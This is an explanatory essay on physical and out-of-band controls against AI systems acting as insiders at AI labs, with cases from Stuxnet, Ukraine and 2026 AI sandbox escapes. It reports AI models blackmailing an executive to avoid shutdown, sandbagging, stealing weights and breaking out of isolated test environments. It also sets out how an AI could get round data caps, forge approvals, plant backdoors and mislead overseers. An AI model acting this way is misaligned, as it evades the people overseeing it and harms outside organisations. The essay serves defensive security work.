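# Analog and out-of-band controls against a capable AI insider

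## What these controls are and what an AI insider could do

Analog and out-of-band controls are safeguards that keep some of an organisation's decisions and records beyond the reach of its own software. An analog control relies on people or physical objects, such as a paper form, a mechanical switch or a locked room. An out-of-band channel carries information without sharing equipment or software with the channel it checks. For example, a clerk who receives a payment order by email might ring the sender on a separate line before paying. Both ideas long predate concern about artificial intelligence, and governments still turn to them when they worry about hackers. SecurityWeek reported that the US defence authorisation act for 2020 included a two-year pilot programme to find weaknesses in the power grid and isolate its critical systems, with analog backups among the proposed solutions. The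 act also called for the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, which brought utilities, manufacturers and national laboratories together to evaluate technology and standards for industrial control systems.

AI laboratories are a newer place to use such controls. Their staff increasingly have AI systems write code, run experiments and draft reports, and the most capable models usually do this work inside the company for weeks or months before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists what these internal models can often reach: training infrastructure, the pipelines that run safety tests, security controls, private code, and the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. A system with that much access could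 in principle falsify the information staff see or forge their orders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to guard against sabotage and theft by their own models, under the heading of insider threats.

### The AI insider

The word "insider" comes from personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of trusted staff. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply it to any person who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and suggest that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". But betrayal seems to imply a motive, and it is hard to say what a motive would be in a language model. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, avoid this problem by drawing on US government policy, under which an insider need only have authorised access and take actions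 that can do damage, wittingly or not. By this definition, a model that discloses a classified document by mistake is an insider risk, and so is one that leaks it on purpose.

An AI insider is an AI system with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or staff that acts against the organisation's interests, whatever the cause. That might be misalignment (goals that the developers did not intend), instructions that an outsider planted, tampering with the training data, or simple error. Delaney and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes failures of ability, such as writing wrong code for a task that was too hard. The wider definition is more useful for physical controls, because a switch that cuts the power works the same way whatever made the system misbehave. The cause does matter when someone is looking for the harm, because a system that has simply made an error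 is not trying to hide it.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a June 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional firm's email. The model found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some propensity to blackmail. By May 2026 the company was reporting a rate near zero for one of its later models. Pistillo and colleagues also describe models sabotaging work, lying to overseers and trying to copy out their own weights in research settings, but they caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use. That caution seems right, since the experimenters designed these scenarios to make misbehaviour tempting. However, AI agents did get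 out of their test environments in the isolation failures of 2026, and an organisation can justify these controls without believing that its AI is hostile.

Organisations base much of what they know about insiders on humans, and AI insiders differ from humans in ways that determine which controls can work. The first difference is how many of them there can be. Buck Shlegeris describes two styles of security in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Companies restrict outsiders, such as website users, with fixed automated limits, because there are many users and they need little access. They control their own engineers through human labour, such as code review and joint sign-off, because there are few engineers and they need a lot of access. He argues that AI workers combine the difficulties of both groups, because they need the access of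 staff and outnumber the people watching them.

The copies also share one model. A commenter on the essay observed that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their client, but would find it much easier if they had the same brain. Another pointed out that a firm can dismiss one bad developer in a hundred, whereas a fix for one bad AI instance has to apply to all hundred. A second copy that checks the first is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a second person. The risk is what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Martin and Mercer propose having models from different vendors check each other, which should help, though the checks would still be software.

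Shlegeris says he is unsure whether AI workers will need such wide access, and several commenters doubted it. One guessed that a lab could get most of the benefit from a fifth of the access. Another expected separate agents for writing code, reviewing it and guarding sensitive data, much as companies already divide these jobs among people. If narrow permissions turn out to be practical, a lab can rely mostly on ordinary software limits and reserve its slow physical controls for a handful of decisions. But labs have an incentive to grant wide access, because an agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to build.

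Having to wait for a colleague's sign-off makes it hard for a person to do major damage quickly, even though nobody designed the delay as a security measure. AI systems act faster, which removes this protection, and they read far more. Martin and Mercer note that large-scale access "goes with the territory", since bulk processing is the reason to deploy them. Sanctions are also a weaker deterrent, because it is unclear what it would mean to hold a model accountable, while a human insider caught probing the defences can expect to lose their job or go to prison.

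An AI system has no body. Martin and Mercer call physicality a significant difference "at least, for now", since most AI systems can affect physical objects only through something else, such as a plant's control system. Analog controls exploit this limitation. The advantage may not last, because they describe the gap as rapidly shrinking as robots and drones improve. It was also never complete, because an AI system can ask a person to do the physical task.

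The last difference is that an AI insider can influence what its overseers read. Graves, who studies intelligence agencies, argues that an AI system which selects, ranks and summarises reports has shaped an analyst's view before the analyst begins to think. She compares such a system to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to run the anti-Soviet section of British counterintelligence and could therefore see what his own service suspected. Few human insiders reach such a position, but an AI system that drafts a lab's reports and helps with its security monitoring has something like it by default.

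Graves also tells how the FBI caught Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the bureau's counterintelligence division for more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not find him. The bureau got its proof, including physical evidence, from a Russian source, a channel Hanssen did not manage. Defenders can pause an AI insider, copy it, test it at scale and partly inspect its internal workings, which they could never do with Hanssen. But most of those inspections run on the lab's own computers, and the AI may have written some of the code they rely on.

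### Five harms

Delaney and colleagues sort the possible damage by outcome, into sabotage of research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the weights. Sorting by what the AI system acts on is more practical for choosing controls, and gives five harms.

An AI insider could copy model weights out of the developer's systems. This is the one harm that can't be remedied, because the developer loses control of the model entirely and whoever receives the copy can remove its safeguards. Discovering the theft a week later does little good, so the controls have to prevent it.

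Altering records or test results is less conspicuous. A model that helps to train and test its successors could corrupt the code, the data or the automated graders, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such actions could compound over time and be hard to detect. They also describe sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging needs a different defence, because a tamper-proof record prevents a result from being edited later but doesn't correct one that was false when it was recorded.

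An AI insider might also forge a person's approval. In an office that runs on software, an approval is data, such as a click, a message or an entry in a ticketing system, and an AI system that can write to the place where approvals are recorded may be able to create one. Martin and Mercer list personation (posing as someone else) among the ways an AI insider might gain further access.

Fourth, an AI insider could leave a genuine approval in place and change the system afterwards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and lists misaligned AI agents among the threats to it, along with hostile states, human insiders and terrorists. The change can be small. The paper cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of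 very different sizes. A reviewer who had already approved a training set would be unlikely to notice 250 added documents by reading through it again.

The fifth harm is persuading staff with false information. This needs no intrusion, and when it works, all the logs are correct and all the signatures are real. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI system that tells its manager it cannot do its job without wider access. They also observe that people may over-trust a system that is nearly always right, and so believe it when it tells one very damaging lie.

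An AI insider can substitute one of these harms for another. If a lab makes approvals impossible to forge, the insider has a reason to persuade someone to grant a real one. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an arms race, and that description applies here too.

### Two different properties

"Analog" describes what a safeguard runs on, and "out-of-band" describes whether a message is independent of the thing it is supposed to check. The terms are easy to confuse because a face-to-face conversation or a sealed letter can be both.

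| Example | Analog? | Out-of-band? |
|---|---|---|
| A message in the lab's own chat system | No | No |
| A phone call over a network separate from the lab's | No | Yes |
| A printout of a summary that the AI system wrote | Yes | No |
| A reading that an engineer takes from a mechanical gauge and writes down by hand | Yes | Yes |

The phone call is digital from end to end, but it still helps because an AI system that controls the lab's network doesn't control the network carrying the call. If the manager had used the office phone, which in many buildings runs over the same network as everything else, the answer in the last column would be "No". Nobody can edit the printout remotely once it has left the printer, but it still contains whatever the AI system wrote.

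NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's catalogue of safeguards, gives a similarly broad account of out-of-band channels. Its examples include direct access to a machine without a network, network paths physically separate from those that carry everyday traffic, and non-electronic paths such as the post. According to the catalogue, a compromise of the everyday channel will not affect the separate one. This is true of interception and tampering in transit, but a separate channel does not protect against a sender who has already been misinformed. For example, a colleague who has read only the AI system's summary could repeat its errors in a posted letter that nobody has tampered with.

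### What the AI must touch and whom it must deceive

Asking what the AI system would have to touch, and whom it would have to deceive, to defeat a given control clears up most of the confusion over labels. Here, "touch" means to alter anything, such as a file, a cable or a sheet of paper in a safe, by any means, including a robot or a helpful employee. "Deceive" means only to cause a false belief. Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend to mislead in the human sense, but the question applies either way.

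To get into a room with a mechanical lock, the system has to deceive whoever holds the key. If the lock opens to an electronic badge, then however thick the door is, the system may only have to alter the badge database.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue for a model's safety in terms of its means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Physical controls affect only opportunity. The researchers consider arguments from opportunity strongest when someone regularly tests the controls by attacking them, and they call relying on controls alone a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model.

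Suppose a manager at an AI lab has to approve a large training run. An AI system has written a two-page summary of the plan, the data and the safety tests on the previous version. The summary is clean and plausible and has the right citations, like the morning brief that Graves imagines on an intelligence analyst's desk. The manager reads it and clicks "approve". To get a bad run past this control, the AI system only has to deceive one person, and it can do so in the summary that person asked it to write, without touching anything else.

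The lab might respond by having the manager print and sign the summary and a colleague lock it in a safe. This makes the approval harder to forge or alter, because doing so would now require getting into the safe or fooling the colleague. But if the summary left out a failed test, the signed copy leaves it out too. The lab might also call the engineer in charge on a separate line to confirm that the engineer wants the run to go ahead. If the engineer knows about the tests only from the same two-page summary, the AI system can deceive both the manager and the engineer with the same omission.

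To check the summary, the manager could pick a few of the reported tests at random and have an engineer repeat them on a machine that the AI system cannot reach. To hide a false result, the system would then have to tamper with the isolated machine or mislead the engineer about what its screen shows. This check would not catch a model that sandbags, since it would underperform on the isolated machine too. It also does not cover the time between the signature and the launch. The manager signed a sheet of paper, but the computers will load a file. If the AI system can edit that file in the meantime, someone has to compare the two before the run begins, using equipment that the system does not control.

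## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on outbound data

A lab relies on isolation when it keeps its model weights on computers with no route to the internet, or when an engineer repeats a safety test on a machine that the AI system cannot reach. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which means there is no network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside. A complete air gap is simple to build but nearly useless, because the people inside need new data and software and the people outside want results. In practice, isolated networks therefore have openings, and designers spend most of their effort deciding what may pass through them, in which direction and how fast.

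### How an isolated network works

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network for an AI lab. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking agencies. The standard is written for an opponent with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. A non-profit task force published the draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 after consulting security staff at leading labs. It describes what labs could have in place by 2028 or 2029.

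The March 2026 draft deals mainly with threats from foreign states. It counts a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, and predicts that the defences against spies will cover much of it. But it contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, so anyone who wants to know how the design would hold up against an AI insider has to work it out control by control.

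The design first removes every route to the outside. All equipment is in rooms that meet US standards for handling intelligence secrets, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals and usually no windows. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, and technicians remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment that has them. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter unescorted, and then only in pairs. The network can cover several sites, including a city office, over encrypted cables. Traffic on each cable passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. Isolation between sites therefore depends on encryption rather than a physical gap, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state.

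Within this network, the computers that hold the weights are in smaller networks that the draft calls Weight Enclaves, each confined to a single building. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code on the spot. Experiments that AI models devise run elsewhere in the network, on confined machines with few privileges. A research model's weights therefore stay inside the enclave while the code it writes runs outside, which keeps harmful code away from the file the lab most needs to protect.

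All incoming data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for poisoned training data, harmful code and text designed to hijack a model. Data that passes moves on, and the rest stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the screening is a weak point, because the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a filter that misses a few hundred among millions has failed. If the lab uses its models for security engineering, one of them may also have written the filter.

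Some files are too large for the network connections, so people carry them on encrypted drives. Encryption protects the contents if someone loses or steals the drive, but it doesn't stop a harmful file that somebody copied onto the drive in good faith.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common form, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so the receiving end has no means of sending anything back. No change of settings can reverse it, which makes it one of the few network devices that count as an analog control. However, the receiver cannot confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender has to transmit extra copies or error-correcting data.

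The right direction for a one-way link depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A power plant would point it outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can watch the readings but cannot send commands. A lab that fears its weights being stolen would point it inwards, so that training data can enter but nothing can leave. But the lab also wants to use the model, so questions have to go in and answers have to come out. This is probably why Thiergart and colleagues, in their rules on information flow, mention one-way hardware only in a passage they quote from NIST's catalogue.

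A cap at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave each second. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still applies even if all monitoring fails to detect a theft. But its protection depends on how secure the hardware is. If an administrator can raise the limit from a management console, an AI system that gains access to the console can raise it too.

The enclaves that the draft calls "air-gapped subnetworks" are not strictly air-gapped, because code goes in and answers come out over a connection. The label could lead a manager to think that nothing can leave, when the protection actually depends on the cap on outbound data and how low it is set.

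### What a cap on outbound data can stop

The time needed to send a file out is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. If a set of weights is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the connection is capped at one megabit per second, sending the weights takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Under the same cap, a message of 5,000 characters, at one byte per character, is 40,000 bits and takes about 0.04 seconds.

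| Cap on outbound data | One terabyte of weights | A 5,000-character message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.00004 seconds |
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 0.0025 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.04 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 0.4 seconds |

If someone is looking, ninety-three days gives the lab a good chance of noticing. Thiergart and colleagues say each lab should choose the number based on the size of its model and the threat it expects. They also say the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send across the boundary.

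That assumption may not hold for long in the labs the draft is about, which are close to fully automating AI research. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model work in the enclave and each writes 200 characters a second. Together they produce 16 megabits per second. A cap high enough to let all of that text out would also let the terabyte out in less than six days.

The draft suggests several ways to keep outbound traffic small. A lab can place systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, send out summaries instead of raw results, and remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. These measures would all work against a thief, but overseers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so a lab that removes it at the boundary has to monitor it inside the enclave. The draft also suggests sending out only high-level experiment plans, which less capable models in the wider network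 then carry out. This would be risky with a misaligned model, because a plan is only a few pages of text, which the cap on outbound data barely slows, and the weaker models may not understand what the plan is for.

The draft allows a lab to have several enclaves at different sites. If ten of them hold the same weights and each has its own one-megabit cap, an insider able to act in all ten could send a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over nine days. The lab would have to set a single limit covering all the copies.

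The draft also allows an approved way round the cap, since any larger transfer goes out on encrypted physical media. Someone who carries a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, more than 13,000 times the speed of the capped connection. An AI system could ask for such a transfer, or write the request that a tired colleague approves. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on the rules for who may carry what out of the building.

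A hardware cap can stop the theft of weights, but it can't stop a model from manipulating the people who read its outputs. A two-page summary that persuades a manager to approve a training run is about 5,000 characters long. To delay it by a single day, a lab would have to set the cap below half a bit per second. Nobody could use the model at that rate, and the terabyte of weights would take more than 500,000 years to send. A usable cap would also let through short secrets, such as a password, a cryptographic key or the main idea behind a new training method. Thiergart and colleagues add traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages, which may catch some of this, but those are software and can miss things.

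### Stuxnet

People who argue against air gaps usually cite Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that almost certainly targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant enriched uranium in groups of 164 gas centrifuges, fragile machines whose rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard, ran the valves and motors, and engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) points out that the control systems had no connection to the internet.

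The Stuxnet attackers relied on people to carry the malware across the air gap. According to Symantec's report *Stuxnet 0.5*, an early version spread only by infecting the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so it depended on somebody passing a file on by removable drive or email. Later versions could also copy themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks.

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* speculates that a contractor or an insider, knowingly or not, brought these later versions into the organisation. The software would then have spread through the local network until a removable drive carried it to a computer that never connected to an untrusted network. The evidence of where the infections began is firmer, because each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Using 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to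 ten starting points in five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran.

Ralph Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, identifies contractors as the main route into a well-defended plant. An attacker who targeted the plant directly would have to get past firewalls, one-way links and intrusion detectors. Contractors had weaker security and were allowed to connect their laptops to the plant's most critical systems. Langner, a consultant on industrial control systems, remarks that his field had discussed malicious insiders for years but had overlooked those who help an attacker unknowingly. Contractors also took infected laptops to their other clients, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

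Stuxnet also misled the plant's operators, though popular accounts tend to merge two different attacks. The earlier one, found in a version that someone submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007, aimed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and looped them on the control-room screens while it closed valves and let the real pressure climb. The plant's own control program kept running, but it and any software alarms received the same false values. The attack apparently also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices that release excess pressure would register a dangerous level as normal.

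The attack that began in 2009 targeted rotor speed and did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the plant's control program and drove the rotors to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again over fifty minutes. This risked breaking the rotors, because they vibrate as they pass through certain speeds. Any screen that read from the controller would have shown the values from just before the attack, since the program that updated them had stopped. These frozen values would have looked normal because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation.

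Langner thinks experienced staff could have detected the later attack by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall. The sound of at least 164 rotors slowing from full speed and speeding up again did not pass through the controllers, so it was an unplanned out-of-band channel, but apparently nobody was listening to it.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet did remains uncertain. Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. They call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Centrifuges of this type already broke at rates of up to 10% a year, and the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of machines. Langner, who also calls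 the outcome unclear, argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early and confuse the engineers, since destroying hundreds at once would have exposed the operation.

Iran replaced those centrifuges after the attackers had switched to targeting rotor speed, so the best evidence of damage comes from the period of the frozen readings rather than that of the replayed 21-second loop. The frozen readings were a cruder deception than the loop, but they may have been good enough.

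An AI insider would start from a better position than the people who wrote Stuxnet, who had to get their file onto a contractor's laptop. An AI system that writes a lab's code already produces the files that engineers carry to isolated machines. If an engineer repeats a safety test on such a machine but copies the test script from a folder the AI system maintains, the machine will run whatever the AI system put in the script.

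### The isolation failures of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, across three incidents, an environment that staff believed to be offline had live internet access, and in all six the model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody had noticed them before the review in late July. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything either.

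The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, and a misconfiguration that left the machines online. Staff believed the machines were offline. The models had been told they had no internet access, so for most of each run they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. An older model continued after recognising that a target was real, while the newest one stopped.

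A model got into somebody's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is less reassuring than it seems, because it doesn't measure how often the air gap was missing.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had disabled internet access in the models' environment but kept one permitted service, which let them install software packages. The models still reached the internet, and from there Hugging Face. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but they found ways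 to communicate and divide up the work.

A team inside OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access as early as late May. In early July, security staff opened an incident over the permitted service, and they had rebuilt it by 8 July. Agents were back on the internet the same day, but the alert that led investigators to the whole affair did not come until 19 July. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

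Isolation failed in different ways at Natanz, Anthropic and OpenAI. At Natanz, people carried the attack across an air gap. Anthropic's test environments had no air gap. OpenAI's models got out despite a barrier that had a permitted exception. A lab that treats these as one problem will probably choose the wrong remedy, because strengthening an existing barrier would not have helped in any of the three cases.

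### Checking that the gap is there

Langner counts the emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches among the wrong lessons people drew from Stuxnet. He has a point, since an air gap doesn't stop a contractor with a laptop. But the gap did make the attackers' work harder. Symantec's analysts explain that the target computers probably couldn't make outbound connections, so everything needed for the sabotage had to be in the Stuxnet file from the start. The attackers also needed somebody to carry it in and, by Langner's account, had no technical means of calling off the attack once it reached the controllers. An attacker with a live connection to the plant would have faced none of these difficulties. Such failures are reasons to verify isolation rather than give it up.

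The easiest air-gap failure to catch is a gap that never existed. Before the run, someone tries every path to the outside from the supposedly isolated machine. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths beforehand, and log monitoring during the tests, among the measures that would have helped expose the problem sooner. The check has to be repeated because a later settings change can undo the isolation. When two companies share the work, one named person should be responsible for the check, and that person shouldn't rely on the AI system's output or on a status page the system can edit. If the machine needs no network, unplugging the network cable is better still.

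A permitted exception is much harder to verify. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models got out through flaws nobody had known about. Testing can show only that the known ways out are closed, and a large number of persistent agents may search for others harder than the testers did. The agents also had a reason to search, since 93% of the tasks they discussed among themselves during the incident came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A model that can't succeed inside the boundary and has no acceptable way to give up will try harder to get past it.

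Verifying an exception therefore has to include checking what happens after the exception fails. OpenAI has since built controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks, and it is investing in using its models to run automated attacks on its own boundaries. It also found that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, but it had not been running those monitors on these tests. Monitoring matters most in a sealed environment because the seal itself is under attack, even though the seal can seem like a reason to monitor less.

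The alternative is to remove the exception. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, argues for this in The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*. The agents would ask an operator outside the environment, human or AI, for the software they need, and the operator would put it in a location they could read but not write to. He adds that high-security tests normally put such environments behind a one-way link. This arrangement would have removed the service that the models exploited. It would also let the models try to persuade the operator, who should therefore work from a fixed list of approved packages rather than judge how reasonable each request sounds.

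Verifying media that people carry means examining the drive and its contents. Staff can open every incoming file on a separate, dedicated machine and prevent drives that go in from coming out again. They can also compare hashes, short strings computed from a file that change if the file changes, to confirm that nobody altered the file in transit. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody sent, so an infected project file from a trusted contractor would still match. The people who rely on the isolated system therefore also need a way to notice when it misbehaves without depending on its own screens.

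Even a verified air gap does little to protect a network that already has the AI inside it. Senator Mark Warner raised such a case on 11 June at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The public evidence supports a weaker claim. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an unnamed official confirmed the model found some vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test, but added that this does not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

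Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise, not an outside attack. Shashank Joshi, who quoted the remark in *The Economist*, later said that taking it literally was a mistake, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

Warner's remark is therefore a second-hand summary of a test whose results are secret. It also doesn't show that a model can cross an air gap, since the testers were reportedly using the model to probe the networks. But if the official's cautious version is right, some of the most closely guarded networks in the world contained flaws that a model could find within hours when told to look. A lab that runs its most capable models inside an isolated network gives them a similar opportunity to find flaws in that network every day.

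## Hardwired limits, independent instruments and manual operation in industry

If isolation fails and an intruder takes over the control software, a plant can still limit the damage. Some devices have no programmable part, so no command can change what they do. Separate instruments let staff check what the screens show, and people who know the equipment can run it by hand. Engineers introduced most of these measures to deal with accidents, but plants have since needed them against attackers too.

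### Devices that software cannot override

In a spring-loaded relief valve, a spring presses a disc over an opening in a pressure vessel. The gas pushes back with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the disc. If the disc covers 5 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 500 newtons, the valve opens at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The dangerous pressure itself opens the valve, so there is no sensor or program in between to tamper with. The devices that released excess pressure at Natanz apparently did depend on sensors, which is why Stuxnet could disable them by falsifying the sensors' calibration.

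A mechanical overspeed trip protects a steam turbine in a similar way. A spring holds a small weight inside the spinning shaft. The force needed to keep the weight in place grows with the square of the speed, so it is 21% higher at 10% above normal speed. If an engineer has set the spring to give way at that speed, the weight moves outwards and strikes a lever, which releases a latch and shuts off the steam.

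A hardwired relay does the same job with electricity. The relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. On a machine with a guard door, the electromagnet's current passes through a contact on the door, so opening the door breaks the circuit and stops the motor. The control program can still send a start command, but no current reaches the motor until someone shuts the door. A cut wire also stops the machine. The dangerous fault is a relay contact that welds shut, so designers often put two relays in series.

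These devices have no effect while a machine stays within the limits they set. The attackers at Natanz ran the centrifuges about a third above normal speed. A trip set at 10% above normal would have prevented that, but it would not have stopped them from slowing the rotors almost to a standstill. Software can also wear a machine out by running it just below its limit for months.

Engineers still invent devices of this kind. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes a prototype by Tim Roxey, formerly of the US electricity industry's grid safety organisation. The device guards against a danger that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, demonstrated in its $2 million Aurora test. Remote signals to a relay wrecked a generator by throwing it out of step with the grid's alternating current.

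Roxey's box is the size of two stacked packs of cards and sits between the control system and the switches that power a large machine, such as a city's water pump. A simple circuit measures the alternating current and blocks any switching command that would put the pump out of step with the current. The box has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it. An intruder could presumably still switch the pump off, but the city could switch it on again, whereas a wrecked pump might leave people short of water for weeks or months.

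### A gauge that doesn't share the screen's wiring

The most common type of dial pressure gauge contains a curved metal tube that straightens slightly as the pressure inside it rises, moving a needle. If the control-room screen shows 3 bar and the needle shows 9, at least one of them is wrong, and the operator has reason to doubt the screen even without knowing how someone might have tampered with it.

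When the two readings disagree, staff can't tell from that alone which one is wrong, so a plant needs a rule for what to do, such as shutting down until someone has taken a third reading. Without a rule, staff will probably believe the screen, because it has been right every other day. The two instruments can also fail together. If both connect to the vessel through the same narrow pipe and it is blocked, they will show the same false value.

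Unlike a relief valve, which works when nobody is there, a gauge only helps if someone looks at it. An engineer who checks it every four hours has about a one-in-five chance of looking during a fifty-minute attack. More frequent checks improve the odds of noticing the attack, and so does a second needle that stays at the highest pressure reached.

### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives this figure and is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives the same figure but drew on the alert, so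 it adds little independent confirmation. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

The attackers appear to have been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They used stolen passwords and remote-access tools to open circuit breakers, just as an operator would. A hardwired limit would not have stopped this, because opening a breaker is a normal operation that damages nothing. SANS and E-ISAC report that at least 27 substations lost their connection. That figure must be too low, since their analysis also lists 30 at one company.

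The attackers then tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers and scheduled backup batteries to cut out. They also corrupted the devices that pass commands to the substations, so the companies could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a repaired control room. At one company, thousands of fake calls blocked the line customers use to report power cuts.

The companies sent engineers to the substations to work the switches by hand. One company's substations were back after three hours, and according to Fairley most of the affected regions had power again within six. All three companies were still running under constraints when the US government published its alert two months later.

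The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources says in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), its report on the bill of that name, that the attack could have been worse and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities. This is plausible, but automation also made the attack possible. SANS and E-ISAC point out that the three companies were attractive targets because their breakers could be opened by remote command. Staff could still operate the grid manually on site.

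Ukraine was also a best case for manual operation, because the attackers had opened switches and people only had to close them. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, nobody could have repaired the damage by hand. Patricia Hoffman of the Department of Energy testified that such transformers can weigh hundreds of tons and that a replacement typically takes a year or more to arrive (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *S. 3018, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*, 2017).

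CISA advises companies to prepare and practise plans for running or shutting down safely after a breach. It advises them to assume in those plans that the control system is actively working against them, whereas most contingency plans assume that the system has stopped working. CISA's assumption would fit an AI insider with access to the controls, because the AI could keep responding to the staff's attempts to recover.

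### Triton and Norsk Hydro

Many plants now leave emergency shutdowns to a safety controller, a separate computer that stops the process if a temperature or pressure goes too high. In 2017 attackers used malicious software, which investigators named Triton, to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch with a "program" position that allowed engineers to load new instructions. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, said the switch was in that position during the attack. The plant discovered the attack because some controllers detected a fault in their own code and shut the process down.

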